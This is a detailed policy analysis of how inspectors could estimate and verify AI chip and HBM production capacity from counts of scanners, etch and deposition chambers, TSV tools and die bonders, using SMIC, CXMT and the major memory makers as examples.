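Measurements of chips made with SMIC's N+3 process show that it is closer to a 7-nanometre process than to the 5-nanometre process often described in the press. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and called it a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights, quoted in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, says it is still significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process.

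Inspectors who took N+3's 5-nanometre label literally would assume about 60 exposures per wafer. The metal layers suggest that N+3 needs only slightly more exposures than N+2, so a figure nearer 34 is more plausible. If so, the inspectors would conclude that SMIC's scanners could support little more than half as many wafers as they really could.

A true 5-nanometre equivalent would be harder to make. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible successor, N+4, with a density close to that of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Its third metal layer would need self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), and its second probably would too unless SMIC changed the layout. SemiWiki's analyst expects N+4 to enter production in 2027 or 2028 and to appear in products about a year later.

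Estimates of SMIC's yields vary widely. The TD Cowen analyst quoted by LaPedus put them at 60–70% for 7-nanometre chips in 2025, up from under 40% in late 2023, and at under 20% for a denser process then on a pilot line. The same article gives a consultant's model of three Huawei chips (a phone processor and two AI chips), with yields of 25–46% for a 7-nanometre-class process and 15–36% for a 5-nanometre-class one. The largest AI chip is presumably at the bottom of each range. By 2026, N+3 had moved from the pilot line into phones on sale, but SemiWiki's analyst thinks its yields still look poor. He blames the extra film and etch steps in SAQP more than the scanners, which he considers adequate in number and precision. If he is right, SMIC could make many more working chips without buying another scanner.

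Chinese firms are also adding capacity. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Three plants dedicated to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues forecast slower growth at SMIC itself, of a third in 2026 and another third in 2027, reaching 80,000 wafers a month. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes Hua Hong as a second producer, with several thousand wafers a month expected by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Inspectors would therefore now be wrong to assume that SMIC is the only Chinese firm able to use its scanners for AI chips.

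According to the Nikkei report, the official aim is 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware doubts that China can obtain enough of the other equipment. SMIC's recent growth has been modest by comparison. It added about 8,000 300-millimetre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, including those made with older processes, according to AnySilicon.

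Scanners wouldn't limit production, at least at first. At 34 exposures per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would take 17 scanners at the full rate or 34 at half that rate. Even 600,000 a month would take about 100 at the full rate or 200 at half, and China already has several hundred, not counting any made domestically. China could reach its first target, and perhaps come close to the second, with almost no change in its scanner count. The only warning would come from the status entries, which would change as stored scanners went into production.

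### When inspectors don't know the mix of products

Suppose a state declares 20 immersion scanners and no EUV scanners, but doesn't disclose what it makes with them. At 275 wafers an hour each, without downtime, the scanners could support 670,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres, 118,000 at 7 or 67,000 at 5. If they might run at only half that speed, the lowest estimate falls to 33,000. The highest estimate is then 20 times the lowest, compared with six times for EUV scanners in a processor fab.

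Inspectors can calculate a ceiling without knowing the mix of wafers by assuming that every scanner works full time on 7-nanometre-class wafers, which gives 118,000 a month. The state can't exceed this as long as it needs at least 34 immersion exposures for each such wafer.

A fab may find ways to use fewer exposures per wafer. If it makes neighbouring lines from different materials, an etch can cut one without damaging the next, so the cuts can be larger and fit on fewer masks. SemiWiki describes a patent from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that Huawei set up, that uses this idea to make lines at a 28-nanometre pitch with only three exposures. SemiWiki's analyst thinks four would be more realistic for most designs. To be safe, inspectors could assume 25 exposures per wafer, which would raise the ceiling on output to about 160,000 wafers.

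EUV scanners also invalidate the calculation, because a fab that has them needs fewer immersion exposures. Inspectors could count each EUV exposure as four immersion exposures, in line with TSMC's figures and van den Brink's ratio of 34 to nine. A bigger problem is that a state could make slower AI chips at 14 nanometres. If the agreement covers those chips and each wafer needs only eight exposures, the ceiling for the same 20 scanners rises to 500,000 wafers a month.

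A consistency check requires the state to report, for each product, how many wafers it started and how many immersion exposures each wafer needed. Inspectors could then compare the total with the scanners' own exposure counters. Suppose the 20 scanners recorded 24 million exposures in a year, about half their maximum, and the state reports two million 28-nanometre wafers with six exposures each and 100,000 7-nanometre wafers with 34 each. These account for 15.4 million exposures. The other 8.6 million would be enough for about 250,000 more 7-nanometre wafers, two and a half times the number declared. This gap is over a third of the recorded total, and exposures that had to be redone might explain only a few per cent.

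A dishonest state could close most of this gap by claiming its 28-nanometre products needed ten exposures instead of six. As with EUV, taking chips apart is only a partial check on the exposure counts. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in SMIC's metal layers, but they did not try to identify which layers of the TSMC chip used EUV. They think the second metal layer of N+3 used SADP, while SemiWiki's analyst thinks it used SAQP. This disagreement doesn't affect the total because both methods need one exposure for the lines. The number of cuts is harder to determine from a finished chip.

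The masks would be better evidence because every exposure step uses one. Inspectors could count the masks for a product and use the fab's process records to see which of them go into immersion scanners. A state could add a few unnecessary masks, so inspectors should also choose a batch of each product at random and trace it through the scanner logs. Inspectors would need only the total number of immersion exposures, and a competitor would learn much less from that total than from a list of how the fab makes each layer.

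## Using deposition and etch tools as a second count

Counting the deposition and etch tools in the same building as a fab's immersion scanners can help show whether the fab is equipped for 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre wafers, and whether all of its scanners belong to a working production line. A scanner count alone can't show either, but a count of deposition and etch tools would be a poor replacement for it.

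### What counts as one tool

Deposition tools lay down films in several ways. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react to leave a film on the wafer, while in physical vapour deposition, atoms from a solid source settle on it. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) alternates two gases, adding roughly one layer of atoms each cycle. One type of plasma etcher creates the plasma between two parallel plates and bombards the wafer forcefully, which suits hard insulators and deep holes. Another creates it with a coil, which gives finer control and suits silicon, metal and shallow trenches.

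Most deposition and etching happens in sealed vacuum chambers. A plasma etcher consists of several chambers and a system that moves wafers between them, according to *制程微缩叠加3D趋势，刻蚀设备市场空间持续拓宽* (孙 and 王, 2024), a Chinese broker's report on the etching industry. The chambers sit around a shared frame. If all of them perform the same step, a frame with six chambers can do up to three times the work of a frame with two. A fab can buy a frame with empty positions and fill them later, move a chamber to another frame, or convert it to a different step by changing its gases and internal parts. None of these changes would alter a count of frames.

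The industry therefore often counts chambers. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). TechInsights' *Chamber Shipments* (2026), a commercial report, tracks yearly and quarterly chamber numbers by type of tool.

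Even chambers vary in capacity. Some process two wafers at once, and some deposition furnaces hold about a hundred. 孙 and 王 count AMEC's deliveries in reaction stations but those of its Chinese rival NAURA in chambers, so the two totals can't be compared directly. A useful declaration would list the chambers on each frame, with the type of process and number of wafers for each.

### Why they make a poor main count

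A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month has more than 5,000 pieces of equipment, according to the industry association SEMI. 孙 and 王 describe two SMIC lines in Tianjin where etchers made up 9–12% of the machines. If the larger fab had a similar share, it would have about 500 etchers, or 2,000 chambers if each etcher had four, not counting deposition tools. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer and the most plausible speeds for current machines, the same fab would need only 22–44 EUV scanners.

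The numbers also change quickly. AMEC had shipped more than 6,800 chambers by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *AMEC Targets 60% High-End Market Coverage Within Five Years* (2026), so it added roughly 2,000 in the next six months. By comparison, ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in all of 2024.

A few foreign firms still dominate sales. In 2021, Lam Research had 46% of the world etch market, Tokyo Electron 29% and Applied Materials 16%, while China's AMEC and NAURA had about 2% each. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress in favour of tighter export controls, McGuire (2025) puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, counting all types of chipmaking equipment. He also says that five American, Dutch and Japanese firms make all advanced etch and deposition tools.

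That last claim is too strong. 孙 and 王 report that more than 300 of AMEC's reaction stations had gone to production lines at 5 nanometres or below by mid-2024. TrendForce cites industry sources as saying that TSMC's fab in Nanjing had ordered AMEC etchers of the 5-nanometre class for delivery in early 2026. Some fabs are trying to avoid foreign tools altogether. 北京燕东微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021), an environmental filing, describes a 7.5-billion-yuan line in Beijing for 300-millimetre wafers, planned around Chinese-made equipment. Inspectors who relied on the foreign vendors' records would miss a growing part of China's capacity.

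Almost every chip factory needs deposition and etch tools. One SMIC line in Tianjin had 25 etchers for 10,000 wafers a month at 90 nanometres, a process far too old for AI chips. In a factory for flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, nearly half of the machines may be etchers. A national count of these tools would therefore mostly reflect products that the agreement doesn't cover.

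Finally, a chamber's speed depends on its recipe (the sequence of gases, pressures and power settings for a step), so no nameplate figure could cover every use of the same hardware. Tokyo Electron has an etcher that cuts holes 10 micrometres deep for flash memory in 33 minutes, or fewer than two wafers an hour per chamber. Other etches take a few minutes. Even a small change of recipe can affect speed. The Belgian chip research centre imec (2025) developed an etch that used short pulses of gas to reduce emissions, but the step took longer. It restored the throughput by returning to a continuous flow for the thickest layer.

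### What the ratio to scanners shows

Newer processes use many more etch steps per wafer. 孙 and 王 give 40 at 28 nanometres, 64 at 14, 117 at 10, 140 at 7 and 160 at 5, and attribute the jump after 14 nanometres to multipatterning. These figures are rough. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a model of emissions from chip factories, uses only about 20 etch steps at 14 nanometres, less than a third of the broker's figure of 64. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since the model focuses on fluorinated gases, which not every etch uses.

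The multipatterning method determines how much the ratio of etch steps to exposures changes. Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) increases both. According to SemiWiki, Chinese researchers have considered using six masks for a single layer at 5 nanometres. Self-aligned methods add etch steps but no exposures for the lines, although the cuts still need exposures.

EUV reduces both numbers. imec found in 2020 that a single EUV exposure required far fewer process steps than self-aligned quadruple patterning with an immersion scanner. A later imec presentation, published by SEMI (2024), gives steps per node only in relative terms. *ForgetMeNot* multiplies its etch figure by 0.8 for EUV, based on observed reductions in etch steps. Applying this factor to the broker's 140 steps at 7 nanometres gives 112.

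The table applies these figures to a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month. The assumed monthly capacity is 5,000 wafer passes for an etch chamber (about seven an hour), 100,000 exposures for an immersion scanner and 50,000 for an EUV scanner. The chamber speed is invented, but it affects all three ratios equally. The exposure counts are from ASML in 2014 and leave out some less demanding layers.

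| Process | Etch steps per wafer | Exposures per wafer | Etch chambers | Scanners | Chambers per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40 | 6 immersion | 80 | 0.6 | 133 |
| 7 nm, no EUV | 140 | 34 immersion | 280 | 3.4 | 82 |
| 7 nm, with EUV | 112 | 9 EUV | 224 | 1.8 | 124 |

Moving from 28 to 7 nanometres without EUV more than triples the number of chambers needed per wafer, but it lowers the number per scanner, because immersion exposures grow nearly sixfold while etch steps grow only three and a half times. Multipatterning therefore lowers the ratio of etch tools to immersion scanners, and an inspector who took a high ratio as a sign of it would be wrong.

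The result reverses if the count includes the older, dry lithography machines that print the coarser layers. The number of etch steps per lithography pass then rises from 0.8 at 28 nanometres to 1.75 at 7 nanometres, based on the Gartner analyst's totals of 50 and about 80 passes, respectively. Any rule based on the ratio would have to specify which lithography machines to count.

The ratio does little to distinguish EUV from non-EUV fabs either. Inspectors can see the EUV scanners directly, and fabs that have them still use multipatterning. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* notes that chipmakers use self-aligned multipatterning even as EUV becomes available, because it is cost-effective. imec expected lines with a pitch below 30 nanometres to need several rounds of EUV exposure and etching. Fabs also choose different methods for different layers, so two fabs selling similar chips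 may be equipped differently.

Etch records are more helpful for testing what a state has declared. In the earlier example of 20 immersion scanners, the state could explain away most of the surplus exposures by overstating how many each 28-nanometre wafer needed. But the two million 28-nanometre wafers and 100,000 7-nanometre wafers it declared would need 94 million etch passes:

2,000,000 × 40 + 100,000 × 140 = 94 million.

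The surplus exposures were enough for about 250,000 more 7-nanometre wafers, which would need another 35 million etch passes. If the chamber logs showed 129 million passes, the state would also have to claim that each 28-nanometre wafer took about 57 etch steps instead of 40. Its process records, masks, scanner logs and chamber logs would all have to be consistent with the same false account.

### Finding scanners without a production line

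Counting chambers can also reveal stockpiled scanners. Suppose a state declares that it uses 20 immersion scanners for 7-nanometre wafers. At 100,000 exposures a month each, the scanners could support about 59,000 wafers a month, which would need about 1,650 etch chambers at the speed assumed in the table. If inspectors find only 560 chambers, the fab can make 20,000 wafers a month, which would occupy only seven of the scanners. The other 13 are probably idle until supporting tools arrive, as SMIC's co-chief executive said of some of the company's equipment.

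In this case, the etch count lowers the estimate of output by two-thirds, but in a balanced fab it would lower it very little. Inspectors would still have to assume a generous chamber speed to get a firm upper limit. If each chamber made ten thousand passes a month, the same 560 chambers could support 40,000 wafers a month.

The lower ceiling might not last long, because the fab in this example is short of about 1,100 chambers and AMEC alone added nearly twice that number in half a year. Inspectors could use the chamber count to measure the state's present capacity and the scanner count to measure the capacity it could reach after buying more supporting tools.

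Equipment spending might seem an easier measure than chambers because it covers every kind of machine in one figure. *EUV Requirements Halved* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) cites an Applied Materials estimate that one EUV exposure-and-etch cycle requires about $350 million of equipment for 100,000 wafers a month. That is $35 million for 10,000 wafers a month, or $700 million for 20 cycles. A second exposure and etch for the same layer would add $35 million.

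Most of this money probably goes to scanners. At the 2023 price of nearly $170 million each, two EUV scanners would take almost all of the $350 million, leaving little for deposition and etch tools. Applied Materials was promoting a machine that would replace some of these cycles. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad say their own cost figures differ. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Model* includes the equipment cost of each major process per 10,000 wafers a month, but only for paying customers. Such figures could help inspectors spot an implausible declaration, but a fab that bought second-hand or subsidised machines would appear to have less capacity than it did.

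### Narrower classes that might be worth declaring

Some deposition and etch tools are more closely tied to advanced chips than others. A declaration could cover only those tools, rather than every chamber in every fab.

ALD is the broadest of the three candidates, and declaring all ALD tools would bring back most of the problems of a general count. Fabs use ALD for older processors and ordinary memory as well as for advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASM and Tokyo Electron are leading suppliers, and ASM's *Annual Report 2025* links the company's growth to advanced memory and to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Chinese suppliers are already part of this market too. Piotech, NAURA and AMEC all make deposition equipment. TrendForce cites a report that names Piotech as a key supplier to the memory maker CXMT, although Piotech also sells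 other kinds of deposition tool. AMEC's chairman told China Daily that the company's thin-film technology had reached atomic-level precision.

Selective etch tools for gate-all-around transistors are a much narrower category. A fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon. This leaves thin sheets of silicon with room for the gate to wrap around them. 孙 and 王 say that gate-all-around is the preferred design below 3 nanometres and requires a precise etch that works in all directions. The main suppliers of these tools are Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. SMIC's newest process still uses fins, so Chinese toolmakers have had little opportunity to prove such machines in production at home.

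A count of these tools would not give an upper limit on AI chip output, because fabs can also make AI chips with fin transistors. But it could give early warning. If selective etchers arrived at a fab that had made only fin transistors, inspectors would have reason to ask about its next process. States could declare installed chambers by model and report new deliveries promptly.

Tools for very deep memory etch have the best case for inclusion, because HBM supply has limited the output of AI chips. DRAM, including the dies in an HBM stack, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. To make the capacitors, an etcher cuts holes that can be more than 80 times as deep as they are wide, which is a different task from cutting TSVs. This depth makes the etch slow and hard to control. Sun and Wang identify the etch as one of the main limits on DRAM yield.

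Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are major suppliers of deep etchers. Chinese competitors are further along in deep etch than in selective etch. By July 2026, CXMT was using AMEC etchers in volume production for several key steps, according to TrendForce. AMEC's next generation of etchers, for deeper and narrower holes, was still being tested on the production line.

Inspectors would need to distinguish the chambers in DRAM fabs from the many deep etchers used to make flash memory, and to record which steps each chamber performs. Even then, the count would indicate DRAM capacity, not HBM output, because the same chambers can also make ordinary memory. The count would still be useful for memory, where EUV counts are least informative because manufacturers differ so much in how many EUV exposures they use. If AMEC's new machine passes its tests at CXMT, a complete count will require delivery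 records from AMEC as well as from the foreign suppliers.

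## Counting tools for memory stacking and advanced packaging

Chipmakers use scanners and deep etchers to make ordinary memory as well as HBM. The tools that make TSVs, stack the dies and join the stacks to a processor are more specific to AI chips, which use nearly all of the world's HBM.

### How an HBM stack is made

To make TSVs, a plasma etcher first cuts narrow holes into the silicon. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulator, which separates the silicon from the copper that will fill it, and then with a thin layer of metal. A plating tool fills the hole with copper, which an electric current deposits from a solution, and a polishing machine removes the excess. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, write that the newest plating tool from their employer, Applied Materials, can fill TSVs that are less than 3 micrometres wide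 and more than ten times as deep as they are wide.

The holes stop partway through the wafer, so the copper doesn't yet reach the back. A temporary bonder attaches the wafer to a rigid carrier, a grinder thins it, and another etch exposes the tips of the copper. An HBM die ends up about one twenty-fifth as thick as an ordinary memory die. Plating tools also form tiny solder bumps on both faces of the wafer. The top die of each stack, however, has no TSVs and needs bumps on only one face (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

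A bonder then stacks the dies on a base die, which holds control circuits instead of memory. A 12-high stack has 12 memory dies above its base, so it needs 12 bonds. In thermocompression bonding, the machine presses each die onto the one below and heats it until the solder melts. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies to fill the gaps during this step. SK hynix places all the dies first, melts the solder of many stacks at once, and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Memory makers use both methods in volume production, but the film method is slower, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the bonder maker ASMPT. SK hynix buys thermocompression bonders too, presumably because it still needs a machine to place the thin dies accurately before the solder melts.

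Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. A polishing machine flattens both surfaces, the bonder brings them together so that the insulating areas stick, and heat makes the copper pads expand until they touch. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) puts the tolerance for the polished surface at about 0.2 nanometres. One particle smaller than a micrometre can leave a gap across many pads, so the cleaning and polishing tools matter as much as the bonder.

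### Joining the stacks to the processor

An HBM3E stack (the generation before HBM4, which is the newest in production) needs more than a thousand wires to the processor beside it, too many for an ordinary circuit board. In CoWoS, a thin slab called an interposer carries these wires, and TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer. Placement machines set the processors and HBM stacks on the wafer, and heat melts the solder bumps underneath them. The plant then fills the gaps, cuts the wafer into modules, and mounts each module on a base.

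The website The Machine Behind AI, a fairly weak source, names Lam Research as a supplier of TSV etching tools and Disco as a supplier of grinding tools. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Samsung bought bonders from Toray, Shinkawa and its own subsidiary SEMES, while Micron bought them from Shinkawa and the Korean firm Hanmi. Hanmi also sells machines for interposer packaging, and *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company showed five of them in October 2026.

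| Step | Tools | Suppliers include |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting TSVs | Deep silicon etchers | Lam Research |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Deposition, plating and polishing tools | Applied Materials |
| Thinning | Temporary bonders, grinders, etchers | Disco (grinders) |
| Checking bumps | Optical inspection tools | Camtek, Onto |
| Stacking with solder | Thermocompression bonders | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha, SEMES, Shinkawa, Toray |
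| Stacking without solder | Hybrid bonders | Besi (with Applied Materials), ASMPT, SEMES |
| Mounting on an interposer or base | Placement machines, thermocompression bonders, ovens | Besi, ASMPT, Hanmi |

### From bonders to accelerators

Each memory die in a stack needs one bond, so the number of bonders gives an estimate of HBM output:

stacks per month = B × R × 730 × A × Y / D.

B is the number of bonders, R the number of bonds each makes in an hour, A the availability, Y the share of stacks that work, and D the number of memory dies in a stack. As before, 730 is the number of hours in an average month.

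For an advanced thermocompression bonder, Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, gives a speed of 500–1,000 dies an hour and a price of about $1.25 million. These are general figures from before 12-high stacks were common. Suppose a plant has 100 bonders that run at the slower speed and are available 90% of the time. If 99% of bonds succeed, then 0.99¹², or 89%, of 12-high stacks have no failed bond. The result is

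100 × 500 × 730 × 0.90 × 0.89 / 12 ≈ 2.4 million stacks a month.

One hundred bonders could supply enough memory stacks for about 300,000 accelerators a month, if each accelerator uses eight stacks, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does. At 1,000 dies an hour each, the same bonders could supply enough for 600,000. Yet all 100 would cost only $125 million, less than one EUV scanner.

The estimate is sensitive to yield. If 95% of bonds succeeded instead of 99%, only 54% of the stacks would work and output would fall to 1.5 million. Patel, Xie and Bennett use a similar calculation but warn that it is too simple, because small defects that are harmless in one layer can add up over many. Dies can also fail for reasons unrelated to bonding. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M*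 (2026). That improvement would raise output by about a third with the same machines.

The number of stacks the bonders can make also depends on stack height. SK hynix and Samsung plan to ship more 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second half of 2026. The 100 bonders could make about 3.8 million 8-high stacks a month, more than 1.5 times the number of 12-high stacks they could make. Each 8-high stack would hold less memory, but an agreement that counts accelerators would treat 8-high and 12-high stacks the same.

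A purchase by Micron provides a rough check on the assumed speed of 500 bonds an hour. Patel, Xie and Bennett give the density of SK hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die covers 100 square millimetres and a wafer holds about 600. If 500 of the dies on each wafer work, a bonder running at the assumed speed can use the dies from about 660 wafers a month. In April 2025, TrendForce cited a report that Micron had ordered around 50 thermocompression bonders from Hanmi, enough for 33,000 wafers a month. Micron's total HBM capacity that year was 40,000–50,000 wafers a month. But Micron already had dozens of Hanmi machines and others from Shinkawa, so either the true speed was below 500 bonds an hour or Micron was buying ahead of its expansion in 2026.

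### Why the industry counts TSV wafers

Memory makers and analysts usually state HBM capacity as the number of wafers a month that can go through the TSV steps. Patel, Xie and Bennett explain that converting an ordinary memory line to HBM mainly means adding TSV tools and more capacity for making bumps. TSV capacity therefore shows how much of a firm's memory production could become HBM. Unlike a bonder count, it doesn't depend on how high the stacks are or how the plant bonds them.

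Inspectors could estimate through-silicon via (TSV) capacity by counting etch chambers. The American control list covers TSV etchers that cut more than 7 micrometres a minute. At that rate, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. Ignoring loading time, a chamber available 90% of the time could etch about 5,500 wafers a month. A firm with a capacity of 150,000 wafers a month would need about 27 chambers, compared with about 230 thermocompression bonders that each bond 500 dies an hour.

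A list of TSV chambers would be shorter than a list of bonders, but each omission would matter more. One undeclared chamber could supply the memory for about 25,000 accelerators a month, compared with about 3,000 for one undeclared bonder. A few extra TSV chambers would also be hard to notice in a large fab, which may have two thousand etch chambers of other kinds. Inspectors would do better to count both tools and compare their capacities. If the TSV chambers could handle 150,000 wafers a month but the declared bonders could stack the dies from only 75,000, then half of the TSV capacity is idle, another firm stacks the dies, or some bonders are missing from the list.

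TSV capacity still differs from HBM output, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) lists the two separately for each supplier. The difference is especially clear for Samsung. Industry estimates in September 2026 put its HBM capacity at three to four times Micron's, but TweakTown reports that the two companies each had 21% of the market in the first quarter. SK hynix had 58%, with about the same wafer capacity as Samsung. The capacity and market-share figures don't cover exactly the same dates, and market shares may reflect prices as well as quantities. Even so, a gap this large suggests that much of Samsung's capacity produced dies that failed or that it could not yet sell for the leading AI chips.

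### Capacity in 2026

Most of these figures come from Korean press reports that cite unnamed industry sources, so they are rough. The CoWoS figure is Creative Strategies' figure for the end of the year.

| Producer | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 150,000–200,000 HBM wafers a month | September 2026 |
| Samsung | 150,000–200,000 HBM wafers a month | September 2026 |
| Micron | About 100,000 HBM wafers a month | Expected by end of 2026 |
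| CXMT | No reliable wafer figure; about 2 million stacks a year | Forecast for 2026 |
| TSMC (CoWoS) | About 140,000 interposer wafers a month | End of 2026 |

SK hynix's figure has changed little since October 2025, when TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put its TSV capacity at 150,000. Samsung actually processes around 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, about half of them for HBM4, according to another report. Micron's capacity has grown fastest. In 2024, TrendForce expected it to be only 20,000, which Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributed mainly to inexperience with TSVs.

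SemiAnalysis has published conflicting estimates for CXMT. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett expected its TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of the year, which would mean 40,000–50,000 wafers a month. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet built out the tools to convert its ordinary lines. Making the 2 million stacks they forecast for 2026 would take only about 2,700 wafers a month if the stacks are 8-high and each wafer yields 500 good dies. If both forecasts were right, CXMT would have at least 15 times the TSV capacity its output required. Poor yields and slow conversion could explain only part of that gap. Huawei also has its own HBM suppliers in China, XMC for the wafers and SJSemi for the packaging, but in August 2025 they were operating only at research scale.

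CoWoS capacity is measured in interposer wafers, so the number of packages depends on the size of each interposer. If each wafer holds 16 packages with eight stacks each, 140,000 wafers a month would need about 18 million stacks. On the assumptions above, the three large memory makers could produce 15–18 million 12-high stacks a month. The number of packages per wafer is an assumption, and a modest change in it would alter which capacity is smaller. As packages get larger, the same CoWoS capacity will produce fewer of them, so inspectors would need to know the interposer size for each product.

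### How far hybrid bonding has replaced thermocompression

Chipmakers already use hybrid bonding to make processors in volume. Applied Materials' *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder* calls AMD's 2022 desktop processors, which have extra memory bonded on top, the first significant use of hybrid bonding in high-performance computing. In AMD's MI300 accelerator, hybrid bonding joins the compute dies to the dies below them, and CoWoS then puts that block beside ordinary HBM. Intel began shipping a server processor that uses hybrid bonding in the first half of 2026.

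HBM makers still use solder bumps. Samsung announced in May 2025 that it would use hybrid bonding for HBM4, but the standards body JEDEC had made the change less urgent by raising the stack height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres. That left enough room for 16 dies with bumps between them. In August 2026, SK hynix's Jaesik Lee said that hybrid bonding would not be ready for HBM4E, the next version, which pushes it back to HBM5 at the earliest (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*). The head of research at SEMES likewise expects widespread use around HBM5 or later (권, 2026, *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용*). Difficulties with cost and process control could delay it further (Chiang, 2026, *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*).

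Besi, the leading supplier of hybrid bonders, is more optimistic. It expects HBM makers to adopt the method over the next two years, and its cumulative orders have passed 215 machines from 23 customers, according to *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026). Besi has an obvious interest in that forecast, and the total counts orders for all uses, not deliveries. The total was just over 150 at the end of 2025, and Besi (2026) reported that a single logic customer had installed 30 of its machines.

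Even before HBM makers adopt hybrid bonding in volume, a few machines could add a lot of capacity. Samsung is preparing a line with about 50 hybrid bonders for both HBM and logic (Wang, 2026, *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*). Applied Materials and Besi say their joint system bonds about 1,600 dies an hour. At that speed and 90% availability, 50 machines could stack over 4 million 12-high cubes a month if every bond worked, roughly as many as Micron's entire 2026 capacity would allow. Real yields would be much lower at first. A declaration that covered only thermocompression bonders would still miss all of this capacity, while one that covered only hybrid bonders would miss nearly all of today's HBM production.

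The definition also has to distinguish machines that place single dies, like those above, from machines that join two whole wafers before they are cut. Joining whole wafers is faster, but it also bonds the defective dies, so one bad die can ruin a stack. TechSearch International (2025) reports that Micron prefers to stack single dies for HBM because these losses accumulate. SemiAnalysis lists the image-sensor makers Sony and Omnivision and the flash-memory makers YMTC and Kioxia among the users of hybrid bonding. Image sensors and flash memory mostly use wafer-to-wafer bonding, so a declaration limited to machines that place single dies would leave out much equipment that has nothing to do with AI. The declaration should still cover wafer-to-wafer bonders at plants that make DRAM or processors. Chinese researchers are exploring how to bond DRAM directly to older logic chips, which could avoid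 the need for both HBM and CoWoS, although no foundry in China has shown that it can mass-produce such chips.

### How good a proxy these tools are

The number of bonders can change much faster than the number of scanners. MarketPublishers, which sells market reports, estimates that toolmakers sold 152 thermocompression bonders for HBM in 2024. TrendForce reported that one Hanmi factory could make 264 bonders that year and that Hanmi aimed to raise this to 420 the next. At 500 dies an hour each, 420 bonders could stack the dies from about 276,000 wafers a month, more than any memory maker's current capacity. A year-old declaration could therefore be badly out of date. Hybrid bonders cost more than thermocompression bonders but far less than lithography scanners. TrendForce puts the price of Besi's at about $4.3 million and that of rival machines at roughly half as much.

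Thermocompression bonders also have many uses outside AI. In 2022, Intel owned nearly 300 of them, and a new packaging plant in Malaysia was due to double that number. If each bonder handles 500 dies an hour, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron together would need about 610–760 for their 2026 HBM capacity, so Intel may have nearly as many as the whole HBM industry needs. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, ASMPT reported record orders for bonders that attach processors to their bases and a repeat order for bonders used to make central processors, while memory customers were delaying larger purchases. A national total would therefore be of little use for tracking AI chips unless it included each bonder's location and use.

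However, the machines are less interchangeable than such a total implies. Hanmi had about 90% of the market for HBM3E bonders, and SK hynix bought a batch from ASMPT that did not work for its 12-high stacks. When SK hynix turned to Hanwha as a second supplier, Hanmi withdrew its service staff in April 2025. Patel, Xie and Bennett thought that if Hanmi had not resumed service, SK hynix would within months, or even weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. A list of each bonder's exact model and the products it is qualified for would be far more informative than a count.

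Scanners remain the better choice for setting a firm ceiling on chip output. A state that hid one EUV scanner could print roughly 135,000–270,000 more large processor dies a month, assuming 20 exposures per wafer and before subtracting defective dies. To add the memory for that many accelerators, it would have to hide 45–90 bonders. That would probably be easier than hiding one scanner, because bonders are small and cheap and come from several suppliers.

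HBM and packaging tools are better suited to a consistency check than scanners, because the sites that use them make little for other markets. Inspectors could ask any plant that stacks memory or mounts it beside a processor to list every TSV chamber and die bonder, whatever the bonding method. A plant that makes only phone or desktop processors would not need to list its bonders, but it should report any it sends to another site. This rule would cover the few large HBM and CoWoS plants without listing every bonder in the electronics industry.

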